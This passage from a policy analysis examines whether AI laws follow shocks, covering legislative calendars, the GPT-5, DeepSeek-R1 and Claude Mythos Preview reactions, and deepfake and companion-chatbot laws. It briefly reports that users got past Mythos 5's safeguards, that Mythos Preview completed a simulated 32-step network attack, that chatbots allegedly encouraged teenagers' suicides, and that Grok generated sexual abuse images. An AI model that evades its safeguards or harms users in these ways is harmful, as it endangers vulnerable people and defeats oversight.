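States pass most of their laws in the first half of the year. In Brennen's count, they enacted 121 of the 159 AI laws of 2025 by 1 July and 38 in the rest of the year, then 109 in the first half of 2026. Because of this seasonal pattern, a comparison of the six months before and after 1 January 2026 would show lawmaking nearly tripling even without a shock on that date.

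ChatGPT came out just before the 2023 state legislative sessions. Because of the legislative calendar, any event in late November will appear to set off a wave of state laws, while an event in July will appear to have had no effect. The right placebo dates for ChatGPT's launch are therefore in late November of other years.

Two-year legislative cycles also distort the annual counts. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, and Stanford HAI's state totals imply that these four passed 31 AI laws in 2025. Without them, the national count would have fallen from 131 in 2024 to about 120 in 2025, so they account for all of that year's apparent growth.

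Many legislatures also carry unfinished bills from the first year of a two-year session into the second. *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that by 1 February 2026 legislators had introduced at least 240 new bills in addition to those held over from 2025. A bill that a governor signs in the spring of an even-numbered year may therefore have been introduced more than a year before the event that seems to explain it.

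### A study in which a placebo month came first

Rafe and Das (2026) ran a version of this test in *Coupled-NeuralHP*, using patents and Google searches rather than laws. They combined monthly counts of American AI patents with an index of Google searches for 20 terms, such as "deepfake" and "AI regulation", from 2014 to 2023, then tested whether the relationship between the two changed suddenly at any point in 2022.

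For each month of that year, they took the 12 months before and the 12 months after. They fitted one statistical model to the whole period and a separate model to each half, then scored how much better the separate models predicted the data. A high score suggests a real break. Four months contained a milestone: the releases of DALL·E 2, Stable Diffusion and ChatGPT, and the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The other eight served as placebos.

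February, a placebo month, scored highest. DALL·E 2's month came second and ChatGPT's came 11th out of 12. The average score was almost the same for milestones (−2.09) and placebos (−2.26). Rafe and Das conclude that the milestones do not stand out, and call the analysis exploratory. They write that no milestone ranked in the top three, but their table puts DALL·E 2 second.

The result is weak evidence that ChatGPT made no difference, for three reasons. First, the patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing, so most applications published in 2023 describe inventions from before the launch. Second, ChatGPT launched on the last day of November, so December is the natural month to check for its effect, but the study used December as a placebo. Third, most of the periods tested include some months after the launch, so the placebo months were not free of its influence.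 Rafe and Das also found that one measure of how far the relationship shifted peaked around ChatGPT's launch. The study is more useful as a warning about method, because a researcher who had tested only DALL·E 2's month would have found one of the highest scores of the year and might have credited it to the product.

### Standards on their own timetable

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023. The framework is voluntary guidance on how an organisation can identify, measure and manage the risks of its AI systems. It came out eight weeks after ChatGPT's launch, but Congress had ordered it in a law that took effect in January 2021 and gave NIST two years to produce it. NIST had already published two drafts in 2022.

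ChatGPT did affect later work on the framework. In 2024 NIST added guidance on the particular risks of generative AI, which President Biden had requested in an executive order. The State Department used the original framework as the basis for a guide to AI and human rights. Building on an existing framework in this way, known as layering, was quicker than starting again would have been.

International standards developed at a similar pace. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted principles for AI in 2019. The standards bodies ISO and IEC set up a joint committee on AI in 2017, which began work on the standard ISO/IEC 42001 well before ChatGPT was released. The standard, published in December 2023, describes how an organisation should assign responsibility for its AI systems, assess their risks and keep records. Outside auditors can certify that a company follows it.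 Like the NIST framework, it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

These examples count against premise 1, although the measures are mild. Experts could finish them without a shock partly because compliance was voluntary, which gave companies little reason to resist.

### Laws on the most advanced models

Laws that bind the largest AI developers are a harder test, because those developers have the money and motive to oppose them. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required safety testing before release and let the state's attorney general sue over harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, then commissioned an expert report, which appeared in June 2025. In September 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers.

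New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. According to Brennen, the California and New York laws both require developers to adopt safety frameworks, assess critical risks and report critical incidents. The nearest headline event was an executive order to discourage state AI laws, which President Trump had signed about a week earlier. No accident or famous product launch explains the timing.

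Illinois legislators then passed SB 315, which adds a yearly audit by an outside firm. Brennen described the bill as passed on 6 July 2026, and law firm Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed it as enacted by August. The Hugging Face breach took place in between, so it might have influenced the governor, but it cannot explain why the legislature passed the bill.

The sequence from the Californian veto to the Illinois audits looks like Charles Lindblom's incrementalism. It is strong evidence that legislatures can regulate powerful companies without a new shock, but it does not show that they would have done so without any shock. The first Californian bill came less than a year after the extinction-risk statement, and ChatGPT had already made AI familiar to voters, so the later laws may be a slow response to the events of 2023.

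Brennen reports that only a handful of states introduced similar bills in 2026, and that Illinois was the only one about to enact a full law. Connecticut adopted only the whistleblower protection. All four states have Democratic governors and legislatures, so this approach has spread only to governments already inclined to regulate.

### Delay and retreat

Slow processes can also weaken rules. The EU AI Act was to impose its main duties on high-risk systems in August 2026. Companies were supposed to meet many of these duties by following detailed technical standards. In May 2023, the European Commission formally asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline.

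The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the EU adopted it. It took effect in July 2026, days before the duties would have applied. The new date is December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover, such as machinery. Companies had reasonably complained that they could not follow standards that did not exist. But the delay also gave them and sympathetic governments more time to seek weaker duties.

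In 2025 Colorado postponed the main requirements of its AI discrimination law until mid-2026, and it then greatly narrowed them before they took effect. Texas legislators removed most of the duties on private companies from a broad AI bill before passing it in 2025.

No shock prompted or stopped any of these retreats. As the deadlines approached, supporters of the European and Colorado rules could cite no disaster comparable to the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths.

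## GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Mythos Preview: size of the gain and size of the reaction

Official reactions to three AI models announced in 2025 and 2026 had little to do with the size of their technical gains. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was weaker than the best American one, yet it set off a stock-market fall and several government bans. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest score at the time on a broad index of capability, but many people in Washington concluded that AI progress was stalling. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public, and American officials called in the heads of large banks to discuss it. The three cases test premise 2, that releasing AI in small steps produces fewer shocks.

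### The steps from GPT-4 to GPT-5

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored 125.8 when OpenAI released it in March 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, a gain of 24.2 points. But the highest score rose on ten separate days during those 29 months, as companies kept releasing better models.

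| Date | Model setting the record | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 126.9 | 1.0 |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) | 127.6 | 0.7 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 128.8 | 1.2 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 130.0 | 1.2 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini (OpenAI) | 136.6 | 6.6 |
| December 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | 142.7 | 6.2 |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 144.9 | 2.2 |
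| April 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | 147.1 | 2.2 |
| June 2025 | o3-pro (OpenAI) | 148.0 | 0.9 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 150.0 | 2.0 |

On two of these days, OpenAI released a pair of models that both beat the old record. Counting each model separately gives twelve steps, the largest being 6.2 points. Each score has a margin of error of several points, so the order of the small steps is unreliable, but the total gain is much too large to be measurement error.

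On the day GPT-5 came out, someone who had used only GPT-4 since 2023 would have seen the whole gain at once, while someone who had switched to each new record-holding model would have seen about a twelfth of it. More than half of the gain had arrived in late 2024 with o1-mini and o1, part of the first generation of "reasoning" models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Neither release caused a public shock as large as the one that followed ChatGPT's launch.

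The steps were small because they were frequent. Growth in the best score on the index actually sped up by 90% in April 2024, according to Epoch AI. GPT-4 had held the record for about a year. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead then changed hands 17 times, and that the typical leader kept the lead for about seven weeks.

### GPT-5 as evidence of a slowdown

GPT-5's launch went badly for reasons that had little to do with the model's ability. OpenAI immediately cut off access to GPT-4o and other older models, which some users had become attached to. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* describes the reaction as the largest user backlash in the company's history. OpenAI restored the old models within days, and Altman admitted that "we definitely screwed some things up in the rollout". He also said revenue from developers had roughly doubled in the first 48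 hours, so paying customers did not treat the model as a failure.

*New Scientist* wrote that GPT-5's modest gains suggested AI progress was slowing, and the *Financial Times* asked whether AI was "hitting a wall". Gary Marcus, the critic who had compared ChatGPT to Galactica, called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming" (quoted in Newport, *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*). Altman had written in January that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. By late August he was calling the term AGI unhelpful, according to Goldman (2025), *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*.

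Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* argues that the critics compared GPT-5 with rivals a few months old, but GPT-4 with much older models. When asked for his evidence, the *New Scientist* reporter pointed to two tests. On one, a general-knowledge quiz, GPT-3 had scored 44% and GPT-4 86%, which left GPT-5 at most 14 points to gain. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses a measure without a ceiling. It estimates how long the programming tasks that a model completes half the time would take a human. Its estimates at the time were nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4 and 137 minutes for GPT-5. That is a 33-fold increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4, then a 27-fold increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5 over a slightly shorter interval. Epoch AI also found dramatic gains in both generations on the tests that mattered at the time.

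The name "GPT-5" probably added to the disappointment. *Obsolete* suggests that OpenAI could have given that name to its December 2024 reasoning model, and that it would have seemed more deserved. The same technical progress might then have caused a larger shock.

Still, frequent releases cannot fully explain the muted reaction. Many ChatGPT users moved straight to GPT-5 from GPT-4o, which scored about 21 points lower on the index, and some of them wanted GPT-4o back. They may not have seen the full gain, because ChatGPT often answered with a faster and weaker version of GPT-5. Ordinary conversation also doesn't require a very capable model, and a person who asks for a recipe will not notice that the model has become much better at mathematics.

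### What officials made of it

On 9 August, two days after the launch, David Sacks, the White House special adviser for AI and crypto, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong" (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025). Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints the whole post. Sacks argued that the leading models were close together and kept overtaking one another, whereas people who feared AI had predicted that one model would improve itself and leave the others behind. He added that the models still needed people to set their goals and check their work, and he called predictions of mass job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself". Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*, contrasted the claim about jobs with a survey in which employers linked nearly half of a July jump in layoffs to AI and "technological updates".

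Sacks cited "the latest releases" as evidence but did not name GPT-5 or any law he opposed. He was attacking the fears behind some proposals for regulation rather than a particular rule. His argument is also incomplete, because the closeness of rival models shows only that no company had pulled far ahead. All of them could have been advancing quickly, and the index suggests that they were. Sacks acknowledged that the situation could change. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, went further and called the notion of imminent AGI "harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

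Some observers thought the disappointment was already affecting policy. Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate, said that many people in Washington were treating GPT-5 as a failure. Obsolete notes that President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China came shortly after Sacks's post, but Nvidia had announced in mid-July, about three weeks before GPT-5 came out, that the government would grant the licences. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *GPT-5*, a post on his blog thezvi, that the administration had already chosen to treat AI as a contest for market share and that GPT-5 gave it a new talking point.

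The disappointment over GPT-5 also did not stop the laws most concerned with catastrophic risk. California adopted SB 53 and New York adopted the RAISE Act before the end of the year. The release seems to have affected officials' statements more than their actions.

### DeepSeek-R1: a large shock from behind the frontier

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, when o1 still held the record on Epoch's index. R1 scored 139.7, 3.0 points below o1 and 3.1 above o1-mini, so it did not advance the frontier on this measure. Its score fell between those of the best American models of September and December 2024.

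R1 was impressive in other ways that a capability index doesn't measure. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about a sixth as much computation as training GPT-4, although R1 scored 14 points higher. DeepSeek also published the model's weights, so anyone could download and run it, and offered a free app that displayed the model's reasoning as it worked. DeepSeek had published the underlying model, V3, in December with a reported training cost of about $6 million. According to thezvi, that figure was one reason people overestimated R1, because it gave a false impression of the total cost.

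Investors reacted a week after the release. On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value, and technology shares as a whole lost about a trillion dollars, because investors feared that companies would need fewer expensive chips. So the shock came from the price of the technology and the nationality of its maker, and a smoother release of American models would not have prevented it.

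Governments responded quickly, but mostly to China rather than to AI:

- Trump said on 27 January that R1 should be a "wake-up call" for American industry, which had to concentrate on winning.
- Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill two days later to cut AI trade and research ties with China. It did not become law.
- Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data on 30 January, using the same privacy law it had used against ChatGPT.
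- Texas, Taiwan and Australia barred DeepSeek from government devices within about two weeks of the market fall.
- South Korea suspended new downloads of the app in February and allowed them again in April, after the company changed its privacy practices.

The bans on using DeepSeek on government devices were as easy to impose as New York City's block on ChatGPT. They protected official data from a Chinese company but did not address the general risks of powerful AI.

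The most consequential step came in April 2025, when the US government imposed a licence requirement that stopped sales of the H20 chip to China. Members of Congress had pressed for it after R1, but officials had been discussing such a limit since the Biden administration, so the shock may have sped up a measure already in preparation. The government reversed it within months.

DeepSeek's success as a competitor gave officials a reason to help American companies move faster. Its effect was more like ChatGPT's effect on Google than the effect of the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths on Congress.

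### Claude Mythos Preview: a model the public could not use

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) called this unusual. The company was concerned that a model able to find and repair software flaws could also help attackers exploit them.

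Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* sets out who could use the model: eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it for defence, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. According to the company, Mythos Preview had already found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that a product's makers do not know about.

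Anthropic loosened the restrictions only slightly. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, it later extended the project to about 150 more organisations, but limited the successor models Mythos 5 and 5.1 to vetted users. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that this was the first time Anthropic had published a model card, its detailed report on a model's abilities and risks, for a model it was not putting on general sale.

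In this case, the institutional response came before the shock. Anthropic held the model back because of its own test results, and its announcement then alarmed others. Within days, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large American banks to discuss the danger to their systems. An ordinary public launch might have caused less concern, because a company that refuses to sell a product gives up revenue, which signals that it thinks the product is dangerous. The refusal is also good publicity, which is a reason to want independent evidence of the danger.

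The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview that month on a simulated attack on a company's network, which takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control. The model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. It finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the test does not show that the model could break into a well-protected organisation.

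Marcus argued that Mythos Preview was close to the existing trend in AI progress and that the alarm was overblown. His claim is compatible with the institute's findings, because a general trend averages over many abilities and a model can be near it overall while standing out at hacking. The trend was also steep enough that a model exactly on it could do things that Opus 4.6, only two months old, could not. The disagreement is about whether officials should react when a model departs from the trend or when the trend reaches dangerous abilities, and a bank has more reason to care about the second.

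### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) describes its main provisions:

1. Federal agencies had 30 or 60 days to strengthen their cybersecurity, and the Treasury was to create a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs.
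2. Agencies had 60 days to design a classified test for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers of those models could volunteer to give the government access for 30 days before a wider release.
4. The Attorney General was to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

The order's timing and subject both suggest that Mythos Preview influenced it, since finding and repairing software flaws fits the worries of April 2026 much better than the administration's earlier policy. But the law firm attributes the order to national-security concerns in general and cites no official who named Mythos Preview as the cause. Parts of the order also had precedents in the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for a centre to share information about AI-related cyber threats and for the government to assess the most advanced models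 for security risks. Mythos Preview probably led officials to act sooner and more specifically on ideas they already had.

The order also shows how quickly opposition can weaken a response. Trump had nearly issued it in May but withdrew it over concerns that it would hold back innovation. The final version cut the government's time to examine a model from 90 days to 30 and kept participation voluntary.

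Ten days later, the government imposed a binding measure. It ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that users could get past their safeguards. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it cut off everyone on 12 June. The government let more than 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted its directive on 30 June, though restrictions on Mythos remained for organisations outside the United States. Like Italy's regulator in 2023, officials used an existing power, in this case over exports. Slaughter and May call both steps a marked departure from the administration's hands-off approach.

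### Gain and reaction side by side

| Model | Technical gain | Main official reaction | Furthest stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 index points below the best model | Bans on official devices; efforts to compete with China | Enforcement, for narrow bans |
| GPT-5 | 2.0 index points above the best model | Statements that fears about AGI were exaggerated | Attention |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 of 32 attack steps, compared with 16 | Talks with banks; probably part of the motive for an executive order | Adoption, mostly voluntary |

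GPT-5 fits premise 2 best. A long series of earlier releases had left little about it that was new, and officials found it reassuring. DeepSeek-R1 fits worst, because it caused the largest shock of the three without advancing the frontier. Mythos Preview complicates the premise because Anthropic caused alarm by not releasing the model. Small public steps seem to reduce the shock from an expected product made by a familiar company. They offer less protection against surprises about who has the technology or what it can damage.

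In both releases that led to action, officials could connect the model to something they were already responsible for, such as competition with China or the security of banks, but three cases are too few to establish a rule.

### Does gradual change dull alarm?

Obsolete compares the reaction to GPT-5 to a frog staying in slowly heating water, and suggests that iterative deployment may be "intrinsically flawed" as a safety strategy. On this view, the public judged each small improvement against expectations set by ChatGPT and GPT-4, and dismissed it.

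The same thing could happen inside a company. Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tested whether they could help someone make a biological weapon. It concluded that they "may marginally increase biological capabilities" compared with other open models. If every developer compares its models only with those already available, each release can pass while the total danger grows. Nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them.

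These are arguments, and the best measurements come from research on climate change, where the same worry is much older. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (Frances Moore and colleagues, 2019) studied more than two billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between 2014 and 2016. It compared how much people in each county wrote about the weather each week with how unusual the temperature was for that place and season. People commented more on unusual temperatures, but the effect faded after a few years of similar weather. The paper estimated that people based their idea of normal on the past two to eight years rather than the longer historical record.

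Moore and colleagues then used software to measure the mood of the posts. Extreme temperatures still made people's posts more negative, even where people had stopped remarking on the weather. They had become used to the temperatures without coping any better. This matters for OpenAI's case for small steps, because a quiet public might have adapted or might merely have stopped commenting.

A moving baseline has a simple consequence. Suppose people compare each new model with the average of the past year's best models, and the index rises at a steady 10 points a year, its average pace between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Then:

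Apparent gain = yearly rise × length of memory ÷ 2 = 10 × 1 ÷ 2 = 5 points

The answer is 5 whether the index is at 130 or 160, so steady progress keeps producing the same mild surprise, however capable the models become. Alarm would grow only if progress sped up, or if people compared new models with a fixed point instead of a moving one.

Grace Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a way of supplying such a fixed point in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*. In experiments with 799 people, some participants saw a graph of a town's rising winter temperatures. Others saw whether the town's lake had frozen each winter, a yes-or-no record of the same warming. The lake group rated the impact of climate change 0.4 standard deviations higher, which means that a random member of that group would give a higher rating than a random member of the temperature group about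 61% of the time. Follow-up experiments with 398 people suggested that the lake record made the same gradual warming look like a sudden shift.

Evaluators could describe the British test of Mythos Preview as a gradual increase, from 16 steps to 22, or say that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack. The second description is a yes-or-no fact, like whether a lake still freezes. If Liu and colleagues' result carries over to AI, evaluators could keep people alert during a smooth series of releases by choosing thresholds in advance and announcing when models cross them.

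There are good reasons to doubt that it carries over neatly to AI. Everyone feels the weather, but most people never try the tasks on which AI has improved fastest. Marketing also raises expectations of AI, which doesn't happen with weather. Part of GPT-5's problem was that Altman had promised so much that people judged it against the leap they expected, as well as against the models they had been using. AI also changes much faster than the climate, so a baseline that takes years to adjust might never catch up. Finally, both studies measured what individuals wrote or felt, not what governments did, and the specialists who draft rules can follow a trend that the public ignores.

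### Surveys of public concern

If gradual exposure dulls alarm, concern about AI should have fallen once the shocks of 2023 passed. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited.

| Survey | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% |
| December 2022 | 38% |
| August 2023 | 52% |
| August 2024 | 51% |
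| June 2025 | 50% |
| June 2026 | 52% |

Concern rose in 2023, then stayed almost level for nearly three years. Over that period, the record score on Epoch's index rose by about 35 points, and many more people came into contact with AI. The share of Americans who told Pew they had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025.

The flat trend is evidence against strong habituation, since people did not become less concerned as AI became familiar. It is also evidence against the idea that exposure alone will build pressure for action, because the percentage of people who were concerned did not rise after August 2023, despite a much larger technical change. A steady level of concern is roughly what the moving baseline predicts. However, Pew's question cannot detect a worried person becoming more worried, so concern may have deepened without changing the percentage.

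Answers to a different question gave some evidence that reactions had dulled. In surveys by Bentley University and Gallup, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2024, and stayed at 31% in 2025. Most people now said it did equal amounts of both. The two results are consistent if everyday use persuaded people that AI was useful without making them less uneasy about where it was heading.

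## Laws on deepfakes and on chatbots used by minors

Some AI rules were prompted more by harm to particular people than by general worry about the technology. A fake phone call before an American primary, the deaths of two teenagers who had confided in chatbots, and sexualised pictures made with Elon Musk's chatbot Grok each led people to demand a specific rule. None of these shocks came from a large technical advance, so releasing new models in smaller steps would probably not have prevented them.

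### A cloned voice and a law from 1991

On 21 January 2024, two days before the New Hampshire primary, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, telling them to save their vote for November. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, found that the call had taken little effort. According to its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), political consultant Steve Kramer emailed a script to an acquaintance, who used a commercial voice-cloning service, and Kramer had two versions of the recording 76 minutes later. Kramer's father paid the acquaintance $150. A calling company then placed 9,581 calls for Kramer under a false caller ID.

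The FCC adopted a ruling on cloned voices on 2 February and published it on 8 February, 18 days after the calls. The ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), declares that an AI-generated voice is an "artificial" voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Callers who use one therefore need the recipient's prior consent, with few exceptions.

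The FCC was already preparing this measure before the calls. It had opened an inquiry on 16 November 2023, writing that voice cloning appeared to fall under the 1991 Act. On 16 January 2024, five days before the calls, 26 state attorneys general urged it to confirm this, and no commenter disagreed. The ruling mentions the fake Biden call only in a footnote, although one commissioner, Geoffrey Starks, discussed it prominently in his statement. The calls probably sped up the decision without changing its content.

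Enforcement against Kramer relied mostly on other laws. The FCC fined him $6 million in September 2024 for faking the caller ID, which would have been illegal even if a human had voiced the calls. In June 2025 a state jury acquitted him of all criminal charges, as WSHU's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reports.

Three voters and the League of Women Voters also sued him. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) proposed awarding each voter $7,500 under the 1991 Act and two state election laws. The message was a recording, so the 1991 Act covered it whether or not a cloned voice counts as artificial. A judge ordered the payments that November, but Kramer said he would pay neither the voters nor the FCC, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

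Kramer claimed he wanted to show the need for AI rules, which would make the call a planned shock, but the FCC found that he intended to defraud voters and cause harm.

The FCC's ruling on AI voices may not last. In 2025 the Supreme Court decided that trial courts do not have to follow the agency's reading of the 1991 Act, and Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Why Does the TCPA Equal Chaos* (2025) predicts challenges to the ruling.

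### Two families' lawsuits and a Californian bill

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company on 22 October. According to the Office of Senator Padilla, she alleges that the company used addictive design and inappropriate subject matter to lure her son in, and that the chatbot encouraged him just before his death. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, before the claims were tested at trial.

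California state senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots, on 30 January 2025, 100 days after Garcia filed her lawsuit. Garcia testified for it at several hearings. On 26 August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died in April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denied responsibility. The legislature passed the bill 16 days after the Raines sued, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October.

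The Decoder attributes SB 243 to several suicides, including Raine's. *California becomes first state to regulate AI companion chatbots* (Bellan, 2025) reports more precisely that the bill already existed and gained momentum after Raine died. The bill's timing is weak evidence that the Raine lawsuit sped it up, because California's legislature ends its session in mid-September each year and the governor then has about a month to sign or veto bills. SB 243 would have had to pass at about that time anyway.

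The law requires companies to take steps to stop their chatbots discussing suicide or self-harm, and to refer people at risk to crisis services. Chatbots must also remind minors every three hours to take a break, according to SiliconANGLE's *California introduces new child safety law aimed at AI chatbots* (2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and companies must report annually from July 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending the California Business and Professions Code*.

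People injured by a violation of California's SB 243 can sue, so enforcement does not depend on a regulator. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) calls SB 243 one of the first few laws on companion chatbots and the first with protections designed for minors. New York had already required such services to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. In November 2025, Character.AI went further than either state required and stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

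### Grok's pictures and the European ban

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of Musk's social network X could ask Grok to undress real people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that figure from a sample of images. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January, and X restricted the feature.

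When the Grok scandal broke, the European Union was already discussing the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments meant to simplify the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in November 2025. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the proposal did not include a ban on sexual deepfakes. The member states and the European Parliament each added one to their negotiating positions in March 2026. The ban appears only in versions written after the scandal, so the scandal probably led to it.

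Negotiators agreed on the package on 7 May after two failed rounds of talks, according to The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps*. The package, which also delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties, took effect on 27 July, and its ban on nudification apps has applied since 2 December.

According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), the EU ban prohibits companies from selling AI systems that are designed to make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, or that lack reasonable safeguards against such use. It also prohibits anyone from using an AI system to make this material.

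The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep undressing apps off their services. It asked under the Digital Services Act, an older law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce serious risks.

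Nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible that day, according to a German think-tank cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the AI Act, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments.

### Why these responses were quick

| Event | Existing power or draft | Measure | Days from event |
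|---|---|---|---|
| Biden robocalls, 21 January 2024 | 1991 Act; inquiry under way | FCC ruling, 8 February 2024 | 18 |
| Setzer lawsuit, 22 October 2024 | No earlier draft known | SB 243 signed, 13 October 2025 | 356 |
| Raine lawsuit, 26 August 2025 | SB 243 | SB 243 signed, 13 October 2025 | 48 |
| Grok images, around 1 January 2026 | AI Act; Digital Omnibus | Ban applies, 2 December 2026 | About 335 |

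Even the slowest of these took less than a year. Each harm had identifiable victims, which made it hard to dismiss as speculation. Legislators could describe in a few words the act they wanted to stop, such as undressing someone in a photograph. Legislators or regulators already had a law or bill to build on, or soon wrote one. Few people would defend the conduct itself. SB 243, for instance, passed the Assembly by 59 votes to 1 and the Senate by 33 to 3, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025).

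Whether an agency already had legal authority seems to have made the largest difference to how quickly the government responded. Fake pornographic images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X in the same week as the Biden robocalls. She was an identifiable victim, and nobody in Congress defended the images. But no federal agency had power over them comparable to the FCC's power over phone calls, so Congress had to write a new law, the Take It Down Act. President Trump signed it in May 2025, almost 16 months after the images spread. The House had passed it by 409 votes to 2, so strong opposition does not explain the delay.

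Technology companies lobbied hard against another bill that the same deaths had helped to motivate, and their opposition helped to defeat it. The bill would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to minors unless the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom vetoed it on the day he signed SB 243, saying it could amount to a ban on minors using these products. The companies could accept the reminders and crisis referrals in SB 243 much more easily than the loss of young customers.

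Still, these conditions do not always produce a law. In September 2023, families in the Spanish town of Almendralejo discovered that boys had used an app to make fake nude pictures of more than 20 local girls. The case had identifiable victims and a nameable act, and the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, but the final Act required labels on deepfakes and did not ban undressing tools. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) dates the spread of such technology to 2017, so the ban took about nine years if we count from then rather than from the Grok scandal.

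Three things had changed by 2026. Grok produced the images in public and on a huge scale, and one famous company was responsible. Negotiators in 2023 had been preoccupied with other disputes, while those in 2026 could add an item to the AI Act's existing list of banned practices. Finally, the victims included politicians such as Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, and a German study found fifty members of the European Parliament linked to deepfake pornography. This resembles what Balleisen calls proximity.

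The comparison supports premise 1, because years of ordinary misuse had not produced a ban. However, selection bias affects these cases too, so they do not show how often harm to victims leads to a law.

### Narrow rules and the wider problem

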